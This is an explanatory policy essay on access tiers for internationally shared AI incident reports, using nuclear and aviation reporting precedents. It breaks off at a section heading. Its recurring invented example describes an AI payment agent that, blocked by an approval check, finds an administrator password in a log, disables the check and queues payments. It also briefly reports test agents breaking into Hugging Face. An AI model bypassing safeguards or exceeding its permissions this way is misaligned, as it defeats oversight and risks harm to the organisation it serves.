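# Confidentiality tiers and public disclosure rules for internationally held AI incident reports

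## What the reports are, who would hold them and why access is disputed

An AI incident report is a written account of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. It usually covers what the system did, what other systems it could reach, how people noticed the problem and what they changed afterwards. Other developers and users read these reports to avoid the same problem. In the autumn of 2026, several governments proposed sharing them across borders, and any such arrangement needs rules on who may read which parts.

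Disclosure rules are hard to write because a report detailed enough to prevent a repeat is often detailed enough to do damage. It can embarrass the state where the incident happened, expose a company's systems to its competitors, or show an attacker how to cause the same failure deliberately. Removing the detail removes the danger but also most of the report's use. For example, a notice that an AI agent exceeded its permissions at an unnamed firm would harm nobody, but it would give engineers little help in preventing a repeat.

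### The basic terms and an invented report

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts in a seriously unintended way. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The two overlap, since a system can act in a seriously unintended way without causing harm, and a working scheme would have to settle which label applies. Whether anyone has to file a report can depend on the label. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, pointed out in October 2026 that serious failures and near misses may not trigger existing reporting requirements, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

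The originator is the state or company that supplied the report. The holding body is the international organization or secretariat that receives, stores and passes on reports. No such body existed for AI in early December 2026. A tier is a class of information defined by who may read it and what they may do with it. A use limit is a restriction on what readers may do with the information. For example, a regulator might be allowed to read a report to improve safety, but not to fine anyone on the basis of it.

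An invented case shows how tiers would work. Suppose a hospital group lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. One night an approval check blocks a payment. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old log file, switches the check off and queues the payment, along with forty others that the check had been holding. A clerk sees the queue in the morning and cancels it. No money leaves the account, so the event is a near miss. A scheme with three tiers might divide the report like this:

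| Tier | Who may read it | What it would hold in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | An AI agent used a password it had found to switch off a payment check. Staff stopped the payments in time. Organizations should keep such checks on accounts that an agent cannot reach. |
| Member-only report | Participating governments and those they authorize | The country, the hospital group, the developer and the model; the order of events; how long the check was off; what each party changed |
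| Restricted technical annex | Named readers only | The agent's full log, the instructions that led to the behaviour, and a flaw in the payment software that its maker has not yet repaired |

Much of this is easy to assign to a tier. The hospital group's name adds nothing to the lesson, and only a handful of engineers could use the full log. It is harder to decide who should be told where the agent found the password. That is probably the most useful fact in the report for anyone else who runs such an agent, because they could search their own log files the same afternoon, but it also tells a thief where to look. The public summary above mentions the password and leaves out the log file, though another designer could reasonably decide otherwise. Tiers have little downside when the useful details and the dangerous ones are different, but when a detail is both, someone has to choose whether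 to publish it.

The hospital case provides a good argument for wide access. Other organizations that let agents make payments are best placed to prevent a repeat. There may be thousands of them, most with no contact in any government's AI office, and a report that only governments can read will reach them late or never. The same case also provides reasons for narrow access. The payment software still has its flaw, the hospital group may face questions about why the password was there, and a competitor may see the developer's logs. An originator who expects any of this can write a vaguer report next time, or none. There is some evidence from older industries on how often originators do this.

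### The path of a report

A report starts with whoever notices the event, which in the hospital case is the customer, not the developer. Wong made this point in October, noting that what is known about the safety of frontier models (the most capable ones) comes from the companies that build them, while businesses and governments run into failures of their own. Someone at the company or its customer makes the first disclosure decision, which is whether to record the event and tell anyone outside. Some national laws require a report to an authority, but elsewhere governments have to ask. *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said on 13 October that Singapore and several other countries had approached frontier AI firms about this.

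A company can also skip the rest of the path and publish. According to AsiaOne, on 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, and disclosed six reports of worrying behaviour. Anyone could read about those cases, but OpenAI decided what to disclose.

Next, the national coordinator decides whether a report leaves the country and what to strike out first. The coordinator is the office in each participating state that sends reports in and passes on those it receives. Considerations other than safety also affect its decision. The state may own the hospital group, or a security agency may prefer that the flaw in the payment software stay unknown abroad.

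Staff at the holding body then sort what they receive into tiers. They can remove names and other details that could reveal who was involved (de-identification), and they can set a fixed delay before part of a report moves to a more open tier (an embargo). They also have to compare the tiers, because a public summary that mentions a hospital payment system, a country and a month may identify a hospital group named only in the member-only report.

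After that the report goes to the coordinators of the other member states, and each decides which agencies, companies and researchers in their country may see it. The originator often won't see these decisions, so its willingness to send another report may depend on the member state it trusts least.

The holding body cannot publish a detail that a national coordinator has cut from a report, and nobody can recall a detail that a receiving state has leaked. Rules that bind only the holding body would not cover errors by the coordinator or the receiving state. If the hospital group, as the customer, files the report, it is the originator even though the model belongs to the developer. A rule that lets originators control who reads their reports would then protect the hospital group but give the developer no say.

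### What governments had proposed by early December 2026

On 21 September 2026 the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. It came two months after OpenAI agents under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it refers to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The signatories ask governments and regional organizations to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". The call contains nothing else on incident reports, and does not define "serious" or specify who would share reports with whom or whether the public could read them.

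The call also asks UN member states to explore creating an international institution. The institution's suggested functions are setting standards, enabling verification and convening states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. They do not include keeping incident reports, so the call does not propose a body to hold them.

Singapore's proposal is more concrete. Wong presented it on 28 October at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. Interested countries would first agree on common incident categories and what information to record, then explore how to collect and exchange reports securely. The pilot would cover near misses, as well as failures that developers find or users encounter. Participation would be voluntary, and any exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share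 Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

That last condition is the closest the proposal comes to an access rule. It recognizes that participants may have good reasons to withhold information but does not say who judges those reasons, and an originator who is sole judge of its own sensitivities can withhold whatever it likes. The word "securely" adds little, since a secure connection protects a report in transit but does not determine who should receive it. Wong planned to test what works before considering a wider framework, so the gaps may be deliberate. After the meeting, the two hosts jointly announced that experts from countries wishing to take part would continue the work. They gave no timetable, EconoTimes reports, and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

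Wong compared the pilot project to international aviation, where investigators study incidents and near misses to improve safety standards. The comparison is fair for learning from incidents but weaker for access to the reports. An account of how an AI agent got past a safeguard may show others how to do the same with every copy of that model, whereas an account of a misread altimeter seldom helps anyone crash another aircraft.

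Twelve days after Singapore's proposal, the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine AI companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), available on the Dutch government's site, Government.nl. They recognize the value of aligning on incident classification and of sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and on early signals of serious harm. The sharing could be between companies and governments, among governments, or among companies. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism to manage it would help and what its scope could be.

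The declaration has a rough tier rule for evaluations, meaning tests of AI models, but none for incident reports. Signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations and to create a public repository, but they do not define "sensitive". Signatory governments also commit to offering confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks. A report made through such a channel does not depend on the company's decision to disclose, and the access rules then have to protect the person who made it as well as the company.

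Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but the United States and China did not. A reporting scheme with the same membership could receive reports from American companies without having an American national coordinator. Those companies would have to file either directly with the holding body or through a foreign government, which would then see the report first.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, already runs an international AI incidents monitor without any of these rules. The monitor gathers its entries from published news. A journalist has already decided to disclose each incident, so the OECD has no originator to reassure and nothing to restrict. However, the monitor can hold only what reached the press. The hospital group's near miss would not appear in it unless somebody told a journalist, and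 even then the entry would lack the log.

According to dig.watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann named coordinated transparency and incident reporting as the most critical safety infrastructure to develop now for frontier AI, and pointed to an emerging common reporting framework. If companies or governments submit unpublished reports under such a framework, the OECD will face questions about access that its monitor does not raise.

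### Urgent warnings and reports kept for learning

The United States and China have been discussing an AI incident alert system with a different purpose. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Within a week both governments had announced that they had agreed to set up a channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. The Chinese State Council wrote of "AI incidents", and the White House wrote of "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI.

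Bessent has since said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. The threshold for an alert was still unclear on 17 November, with talks due that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They also left open the main access question of whether the receiving government may pass a warning on to its companies or allies.

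Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, list mistrust among the obstacles to an alert system, amid rivalry and accusations of AI theft. They also report that experts see room for cooperation on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity. Mistrust limits what a warning can contain. An American official alerting Beijing to a runaway agent would want to explain what the agent is attacking and how to block it, while revealing as little as possible about how the model works.

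A warning has to arrive within hours, while the facts are still uncertain, and go to a few officials who can act on it. It loses most of its value once the danger has passed. A report kept for learning can arrive months later, after an investigation, and it becomes more useful as more people read it and similar reports accumulate. The hospital group's near miss would never justify an urgent call to another government, but a stored report of it could be quite valuable, especially if four other states had filed similar ones.

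Warnings and stored reports therefore need different rules. A warning channel needs a threshold for sending, a person on duty to receive warnings, and a decision on who else may be told while the danger lasts. A store of reports needs tiers that hold for years and a way to move material between them as flaws are repaired. The Paris Declaration puts rapid alerts and incident reporting under a single commitment, which is fine for a statement of intent but would cause trouble in a rulebook. If every warning automatically became a member-only report, officials would clear the text with their lawyers before sending it, delaying the warning by hours when speed mattered. If every stored report kept the restrictions of the original warning, hardly anyone could learn from the store. It may be better to close the warning once the danger is over and ask the originator for a new report written for a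 wider readership. In the nearest precedent, states share reports of events at nuclear power plants through an international system designed for learning, and alerts about nuclear emergencies are sent through a separate channel.

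## How the nuclear incident reporting system restricts its reports

Governments have exchanged reports of events at nuclear power plants since 1980, through what is now the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) run it jointly. Regulators and the nuclear industry can read the reports, but the public cannot. The IRS is probably the closest working example of the member-only report, and it has operated long enough for its weaknesses to be visible.

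### From a fault at a plant to a report abroad

The exchange began as a trial among OECD countries, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. In 1983 the OECD Council set written guidelines for it in the *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant*. The recommendation, which has no legal force, advises member countries to have their nuclear authorities exchange reports "in accordance with their own rules", which leaves national secrecy law unchanged.

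Each country appoints a national coordinator, who exchanges reports with the NEA's secretariat. An event qualifies if it meets one of eight criteria. These include a release of radioactivity above the authorized limit and the failure of a safety system. They also cover events that did no harm, such as near misses, small faults that keep recurring and faults that similar plants might share. An incident that attracts significant public interest also qualifies if it is directly relevant to plant safety.

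The coordinator may first send a short report, due within one month, with a brief description and any preliminary assessment. A detailed report should follow, normally within three months. Both periods run from the day the incident occurred or was identified, which is sensible for faults that can go unnoticed for a year. The secretariat then has three working days to forward each report to the other participants.

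The detailed report has twelve items:

1. the plant's name, the unit number and the licensee (the company that holds the operating licence)
2. the date
3. the reactor type and its manufacturer
4. the authorized power output
5. the systems or components affected
6. the condition of the plant beforehand
7. how staff detected the incident
8. any radiation exposure or release
9. a description of the incident
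10. possible causes
11. lessons or safety significance
12. actions taken or planned

Material specifications and design descriptions belong in the report too, if they help readers understand it.

The first item means that IRS reports name those involved. The founders protected the reports by limiting who could read them. An engineer abroad who knows the plant, the reactor type and the manufacturer can check whether a plant at home has the same valve. Under the same rule, every member government would see the name of the hospital group in the invented case.

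Participants can also ask for more detail through the secretariat, which sends the answer to everyone, not only the country that asked. This stops a large member from privately gathering better information than the others, though it might also make an originator more careful about what it adds.

### "Restricted" and "Confidential"

The 1983 guidelines sort reports into two classes.

| | Restricted | Confidential |
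|---|---|---|
| When it applies | By default | When the reporting country requests it |
| Who receives the report | All participants in the system | Only the organizations or persons on a list of recipients for confidential reports |
| Who decides on further sharing | The receiving authority, within its own country and for "official purposes" | The reporting country, which has to authorize it beforehand |

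"Restricted" was the OECD's routine label for its documents, and the standard reporting form had the word at the top. The class gives the receiving authority a good deal of freedom because the guidelines do not define "official purposes". Since the system is supposed to benefit utilities and manufacturers as well as regulators, an authority could presumably show a report to a company that runs reactors. It is less clear whether it could show one to a university researcher or a parliamentary committee.

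A country can have a report classed as "Confidential" simply by asking. The guidelines do not require it to give grounds, give the secretariat no power to refuse, and set no date on which the restriction ends. However, the country does not choose who reads each report, because the agency keeps a standing list of recipients in a separate document. The "Confidential" class limits the report to fewer readers and lets the country veto any further distribution.

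Both classes apply to a whole report. The guidelines have no equivalent of the restricted technical annex, so a country that wants to protect one drawing must either restrict the whole report or leave the drawing out. The British authorities prefer to leave such details out. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, advises in *The Role of the UK National Coordinators for International Operating Experience Report* (2021) that reports should ideally be general enough to contain nothing subject to export control. If a report needs export-controlled detail, the coordinator has to follow a separate export procedure.

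Countries without nuclear power can join as observers and receive the reports if they agree to take on the reporting commitment should they ever have a reactor. Observer access lets a neighbour of nuclear states, or a country planning its first plant, learn from incidents before it has any to report. The condition prevents a country from reading other countries' reports for years and then declining to report its own incidents.

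### How access works now

The guidelines have had several editions since 1983. The current one, the IAEA's *IRS Guidelines* (2022), replaced a 2010 edition. The two classes above are from the original design and the current terms may differ, so anyone drafting rules for AI should take any wording from the 2022 edition.

The original scheme covered thermal reactors, the ordinary kind, in NEA countries. By 2021, according to the ONR, the IRS already covered all civilian nuclear power plants, including those under construction or being dismantled. Coordinators upload reports to an online database, where each country's registered users can read them. The terms of use forbid users from sharing the information with anyone else. Each country's coordinator can view its list of users and ask the IAEA to add or remove names.

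The current rule is stricter than the 1983 default in one respect. Each reader now needs authorization, whereas an authority used to decide for itself how widely to circulate a "Restricted" report on official business. The range of possible readers is still wide, so a member-only tier need not be limited to governments. The IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations* lists regulators, utilities, technical support organizations, vendor companies, research establishments and technical universities among the organizations the systems are for.

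In Britain, the companies that run the plants have written most of the reports. The coordinator at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) searches its incident database for candidates, holds regular screening meetings with the companies and uploads the resulting reports. In the ONR's experience, the best reason to share an event is that it offers something new to learn. If the IAEA comments on a draft, the coordinator should consult the company before making substantial changes. This arrangement makes the technical detail accurate because the company knows most about what happened, but it also lets the company give the first explanation of its own failure.

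The British template begins with an abstract of up to about 25 lines that covers the event, its causes and the lessons. Such an abstract could serve as a public summary if the plant's identity were removed, but in the IRS it stays in the database with the rest of the report.

The IAEA uses the same model of national contributors and authorized users for two sister systems. The Fuel Incident Notification and Analysis System, for plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel, began in 1992 and had 36 participating countries in 2022. The Incident Reporting System for Research Reactors began in 1997 and had 62. The IRS itself had 37 that year, up from the 33 that Bilic Zabric and Zahradka counted about a decade earlier in *International Reporting System for Operating Experience*.

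### What the public can read

The IAEA and the NEA occasionally publish overviews of the lessons in IRS reports. For the edition covering 2015–2017, consultants met in Vienna for a week in July 2018, reviewed the 246 reports that countries had submitted and sorted the information into three categories (NEA, 2020). PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience from the IAEA/NEA international reporing system* lists the categories as human performance, equipment issues, and management and oversight.

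That is about 82 reports a year. According to PreventionWeb's summary, the previous edition drew on approximately 240 reports for 2012–2014, so the rate was steady. With roughly 450 power reactors operating worldwide, this averages one report per reactor every five or six years. The IRS collects selected cases and is far from a full record of what goes wrong.

The overviews also come out late. The events of early 2015 were about five years old when the 2020 edition was published, and no later edition seems to have come out by early December 2026. For research reactors, the first public overview covered the period from 1997 to September 2014, according to a presentation by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The IAEA published the next edition in April 2024. The overviews can still help people who train operators, but residents near a plant could not use them to follow recent events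 there.

The IRS rules limit what a country may do with reports it receives, but they do not stop it from publishing accounts of its own incidents. The US NRC's *Event Notification Reports* are open to anyone, with yearly indexes back to 1999. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes a second open American database, with tens of thousands of reports from plant operators since 1980. The paper puts the whole IRS at about 4,000 events. The United States, at least, has therefore published far more about its own plants than the IRS holds about plants in all countries.

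The IAEA and the NEA developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event is. It has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Countries use it voluntarily. In *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, the IAEA encourages them to share events at level 2 and above, and any that attract international interest, on a public website.

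In November 2026 the IAEA's public list contained 24 events, including a theft of medical isotopes in Mexico, which the national regulator posted three days later, and a fault in the steam isolation valves at Spain's Cofrentes plant. Each entry gives the country and the authority that filed it, and often the site. INES provides the public with a name, a date and a score within days or months, while the IRS provides specialists with the causes.

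Entries disappear from the public list after twelve months, which makes it useless for following a plant over time. For this reason the Laka Foundation, a Dutch research group critical of nuclear power, published a list of almost 1,000 past reports (*Laka releases IAEA-list with (near) accidents in nuclear power stations*). The severity scale also handles near misses badly. Wheatley and colleagues point out that an event with a high chance of becoming a major accident, avoided only by luck, can score no higher than 3, while a small release with no measurable consequences can score 4. An AI severity scale that ranked harm and near-harm together would have the same problem.

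### Warnings go through a separate treaty

States give emergency warning of nuclear accidents under a separate treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, rather than through the IRS or INES. They adopted it at a special session of the IAEA in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it came into force on 27 October that year. Unlike the OECD guidelines, it binds the states that join.

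In a reply to parliament, printed as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Nichtveröffentlichte Unfälle in Atomkraftwerken* (1987), or "unpublished accidents in nuclear power plants", the West German government explained the different purposes of IRS reports and warnings under the treaty. It said that IRS reports were neither meant nor suited to tell Germany about radiation on its way from abroad. They were written after the analysis was finished, usually months after the event. The government would inform the public at short notice if it received a warning under the treaty, but it had committed itself not to publish IRS reports.

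Even when reporting is mandatory, countries need to agree on which events trigger it. Albrecht, Fink and colleagues (1987), in *Der WWER-440*, a critical study of a Soviet reactor type for Greenpeace, doubted that the new treaty would bring quick warnings. Czechoslovakia permitted a dose of up to 0.25 sieverts from a single incident. Neighbouring Austria had no special limit for incidents and applied its ordinary limit of 0.0017 sieverts a year, about 150 times lower. Czechoslovak officials could therefore consider an event tolerable and not report it, even though Austrians would have considered it an accident.

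### Countries that report little

The IRS cannot force anyone to report. The 1983 guidelines set no penalty for failing to report, and the secretariat's only remedy is to approach a country about an incident "reported elsewhere" that seems to meet the criteria. In practice, it relies on a newspaper, a national regulator or some other source to learn that a report is missing. A body that holds AI incident reports could similarly compare them with the OECD's monitor of news stories. Neither method would find an incident that nobody had made public.

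The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 obliges its parties to take "appropriate steps" to share important experience with international bodies and with other operators and regulators, but it leaves each state to judge what is important. The stronger pressure to report comes from national law, where it exists. British operators, for example, must have arrangements for reporting incidents as a condition of their licence, and the ONR expects those arrangements to include the international systems.

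Countries' contributions to the IRS are often out of proportion to the number of plants they run, which GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*, a textbook chapter, attributes to problems of local organization. Wheatley and colleagues also found that reporting varied by country. Only some countries attend the annual meeting. When coordinators met near Paris in autumn 2025 to discuss recent events, 23 countries sent people, according to the NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025).

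Uneven reporting makes it hard to compare incident counts between countries. Wheatley and colleagues built their own database of some 900 events, mostly from official public sources. North America accounted for 55% of the power plant events relevant to reactor core safety but only 29% of the world's operating experience, while Asia had 13% of the events and 19% of the experience. This may be because American plants had more trouble or because American regulators published more of it. The researchers warn that their coverage is better for some countries than for others. These figures are not IRS counts, but the IRS has the same difficulty. A country that sends few reports may be safe or may not be reporting its incidents, so a scheme that treats a low count as good performance would reward countries for not reporting.

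### The leak to Der Spiegel

In April 1987 the German news magazine Der Spiegel reported on confidential IAEA incident reports. Green party members immediately raised the matter in parliament, where Ebermann, Rust and Schoppe (1987), in *Nichtveröffentlichte Unfälle in Atomkraftwerken*, asked how long the government had known that countries often reported incidents to the IAEA but kept them from the public. The magazine also passed reports to the researchers working for Greenpeace. Albrecht and colleagues published accounts of 15 of the reports, with plant names and dates.

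The most alarming report came from Kozloduy in Bulgaria. On 21 February 1983, damaged cable insulation made two valves in the cooling circuit of unit 2 open by themselves. The pressure fell quickly, and the emergency cooling system started. The operator could not close one of the valves by hand, but staff stopped the pressure loss by closing a third valve. The study compared this with the opening phase of the Three Mile Island accident and warned that cold emergency water might have cracked the reactor vessel. Greenpeace was campaigning against nuclear power, so the danger rating deserves some caution, but the accounts of the events came from the countries' own reports.

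The leak supports arguments both for and against restricting reports. People living downwind of Kozloduy had an obvious interest in knowing about the incident there, and the restriction had kept it from them for four years. But Albrecht and colleagues noted that information about incidents in the Soviet bloc was almost impossible to obtain by other means. During the Cold War, Bulgaria had used a restricted system to tell Western regulators something it had not told the public. It might have told the regulators even without the restriction, but the case at least shows that a closed tier can hold reports that an open one does not.

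The government answered that nothing similar could happen with German incidents. Operators had to notify the authorities of every reportable event, and the government published all of them in an annual report. It acknowledged only that the IAEA might receive a report of an incident before the annual report appeared. It declined to comment on other countries' practices, which it could not influence.

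The Greens had also found an apparent contradiction. The government's published report said that a pump at the Grohnde plant had failed during a test run on 6 March 1985, but the IAEA report that Der Spiegel quoted said the pump had been defective for some time. The government replied that the correct date was the day staff discovered the failure, and that the pump had worked in its previous monthly test. This explanation is reasonable, but the government had to give it two years late and under suspicion. If a public summary and a member-only report describe the same incident differently, whoever writes them should resolve the difference before a leak exposes it.

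The system continued after the leak. Albrecht and colleagues counted 247 reports by the spring of 1987, the total had reached about 4,000 by 2018, and membership also grew. These figures don't show whether some countries responded by writing vaguer reports, which an AI holding body would have more reason to fear.

### A valve at Biblis

Seven months after the government's assurance, a valve malfunctioned at the Biblis plant in West Germany. Nobody corrected it for 15 hours, and a small amount of radioactive steam escaped during the repair. The event became a public scandal only in December 1988, after an American trade journal wrote about it. Opposition politicians alleged a cover-up, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl demanded a "complete explanation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

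The environment ministry also announced that it had reclassified six malfunctions from the previous year as serious, including the one at Biblis. The plants' operators had rated all six as insignificant. The problem at Biblis was therefore the operator's rating, not the secrecy of the IRS. If the company at fault decides how serious an event is, an incident can satisfy every reporting rule and still escape attention for a year. An AI scheme that assigns tiers by severity would need someone other than the originator to check the rating.

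### What would be different for AI

Most IRS members run reactors, so they both send and receive reports. A regulator that mocks another country's failure may later have to report one of its own. Only a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build frontier AI models. If only developers had to report, nearly every country would be like an IRS observer, reading about other countries' incidents but having none to report until it had a developer of its own. Requiring organizations that use AI to report as well would give more countries incidents to report, because hospitals and banks everywhere run AI agents.

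Ownership also affects who can safely read a report. A British nuclear plant does not compete for customers with one in Korea, and reading about a pump failure gives a rival little advantage. But AI developers sell to the same customers worldwide. An AI scheme that copied the IRS list of users, which includes vendor companies and technical universities, would show a developer's failures to its competitors. Governments also have less control over AI companies. A nuclear operator needs a licence, and a regulator can make reporting a condition of it, but AI developers can generally operate without one.

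The nuclear timetable suits reactors that run for forty years. A detailed report that arrives after three months is still useful when the same valve will be in service decades later. An AI developer may have replaced the model within three months, and hardly anyone would still be using that model by the time an overview as slow as the NEA's appeared. Some lessons, such as the advice to search log files for passwords, would also apply to the next agent, so an overview built around such lessons would stay useful longer than one built around models.

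The hardest difference between nuclear and AI reports concerns information that could help attackers. The nuclear field largely shares safety and security information separately. The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information* advises states to identify, classify and secure any information that could help someone plan an attack. The IAEA's guide to learning from events, *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations*, excludes security-related experience because it is confidential. This separation makes it easier to let engineers at many companies read IRS reports. AI reports often cannot be divided this way, as with the password in the log file.

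The 1983 classes would not suit the hospital group's report. If it were classed as "Restricted", every participating country would learn of the unrepaired flaw in the payment software within three working days. Classing it as "Confidential" would limit knowledge of the flaw to a few named readers, but only those readers would receive the warning about log files.

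## Whether confidentiality makes states and companies report more

Countries have sent reports to the restricted nuclear system for more than forty years, though unevenly. This does not prove that they report because the system is restricted. An originator also considers whether a report could bring punishment, whether the law requires one, how much work it takes, and whether somebody else will reveal the event anyway. Reforms usually change several of these factors at once, so a rise in reports after a confidentiality law may have little to do with confidentiality.

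### A simple model of the decision

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. It concerns a company that knows of an event nobody outside has noticed. Five quantities affect its choice:

- D is the loss if the event becomes public.
- S is the extra loss if the event surfaces after the company has hidden it.
- q is the chance that the event surfaces anyway.
- λ is the chance that a report makes public an event that would otherwise have stayed hidden.
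- B is the benefit of reporting, such as technical help.

A silent company loses D + S if the event surfaces, so its expected loss is q(D + S). A company that reports still has the chance q of losing D. It has a further chance, (1 − q)λ, of losing D because of the report itself, and it gains B. The term qD is in both totals and cancels out. Reporting therefore pays when

B + qS > (1 − q)λD

Suppose that D is 100, S is 50, B is 2 and q is 0.2, so the left side is 12. If the holding body publishes every report, λ is 1 and the right side is 80, so a state or company does better by staying silent. If the body keeps reports closed and λ falls to 0.1, the right side is 8 and reporting is the better choice. The table shows the results for other values of q and λ.

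| Situation | q | λ | Left side | Right side | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The body publishes every report | 0.2 | 1 | 12 | 80 | Silence |
| Reports are closed and rarely leak | 0.2 | 0.1 | 12 | 8 | Reporting |
| Reports are closed but often leak | 0.2 | 0.3 | 12 | 24 | Silence |
| Reports are closed and rarely leak, but outsiders would hardly ever discover the event | 0.05 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 9.5 | Silence |
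| The body publishes every report, but outsiders would probably discover the event | 0.7 | 1 | 37 | 30 | Reporting |

With q at 0.2, λ has to stay below 0.15, and every additional reader makes that harder. If 16 member states each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, λ would be just under 0.15. A seventeenth member would push it above that limit, making it better not to report. Leaks can also come from outside the membership. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report of an attack on an AI agent should contain. Their feedback included warnings that reports could leak data and that attackers could target the reporting infrastructure.

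Reports need less confidentiality when outsiders are likely to discover the incident anyway. Once the probability of discovery, q, passes about 0.65, a company is better off reporting an incident even if the report is published in full, because reporting avoids the extra loss from being found to have hidden it. When outsiders would hardly ever discover an incident, as with the hospital group's near miss, confidentiality has to be almost perfect for reporting to be worthwhile.

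The model also shows why confidentiality and immunity are different protections. Suppose an authority imposes a penalty P whenever it learns of an event, whether or not the company reported it. The company always pays P for a reported event but pays it for a hidden event only if the event surfaces, so the right side grows by (1 − q)P. With P at 10, the right side for the closed system rises from 8 to 16, and the company is again better off staying silent, even though the public is no more likely to hear of the event.

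A legal duty to report adds a fine for silence to S, but the fine matters only if the authority has a fair chance of finding out about the incident. With full publication and q at 0.2, S would have to rise from 50 to 390 before reporting became the better choice.

### Danish aviation before and after 2001

Denmark comes closest to a test, because disclosure there first increased and then stopped, within about five years. In the 1990s Danish pilots filed reports voluntarily, with no protection against prosecution or against the authorities releasing a report to the press on request, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). In 1997 the civil aviation authority had to reveal the contents of reports under the freedom of information act. Airlines and other operators complained, and the accident investigators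 stopped giving the authority additional information. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of its directors.

This is the best evidence on the effect of disclosure alone, since nothing suggests that the penalties or the duty to report changed in those years. The law had apparently allowed releases all along, so reporters seem to have reacted to seeing one happen. However, Christensen gives no monthly figures and no comparison with another country, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

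In 2000 the chairman of Denmark's air traffic controllers' association went on national television to describe the obstacles to reporting, and parliament took up the matter. The resulting law came into force in August 2001 and made reporting compulsory for pilots, controllers, and certified mechanics and airports, with a fine for failing to report. Anyone who reported within 72 hours received immunity, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. The law also exempted the reports from freedom of information requests and made breaching their confidentiality an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024).

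The most often quoted result comes from Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control. It received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists. Most of this increase probably reflects a longer list of what controllers had to report, which now included small deviations and equipment faults. Reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. All 15 earlier reports seem to have been about losses of separation, so this threefold rise is the fairer comparison.

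Denmark told an international conference in 2003 that pilots' reports had risen by more than 75% over the first two years. If the earlier halving applied to pilots and lasted until 2001, a 75% rise would have brought their reports back to only about 88% of the 1996 level. The law may therefore have done more to reverse the decline from 1997 than to create a new willingness to report. The recovery did last, however, and the authority was still averaging about 308 reports of all kinds a month by March 2007.

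It is impossible to say how much of the rise in reporting came from confidentiality, because immunity and the legal duty to report took effect on the same day. Naviair also introduced electronic forms, set up a new department with six investigators and recording specialists, and began telling controllers what had been done with their reports. When managers explained the law, the controllers raised concerns about both confidentiality and punishment.

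A Dutch case helps separate the effect of confidentiality from the effect of protection against prosecution. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport after seeing another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Dutch controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports, the journalist Moxon reported for FlightGlobal. The confidentiality rules had not changed, so fear of prosecution is the most likely explanation, although a trial also brings publicity.

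New Zealand offered confidentiality without full immunity. Anyone filing a compulsory report could ask the aviation authority to remove identifying information, but few did. The authority still believed that many people hesitated to report, and it blamed laws that made carelessness an offence. It wanted parliament to limit those offences to recklessness, according to GAIN Working Group E. Removing names seems to do little to reassure people who fear the authority that reads their reports.

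The European Union later adopted a similar combination of duty and protection for all its members. The European Commission reviewed the current regulation after five years and credited it with more, and more complete, reports, but found that authorities had trouble applying the rules on when to punish. That review cannot isolate the effect of confidentiality either.

### NASA's voluntary system

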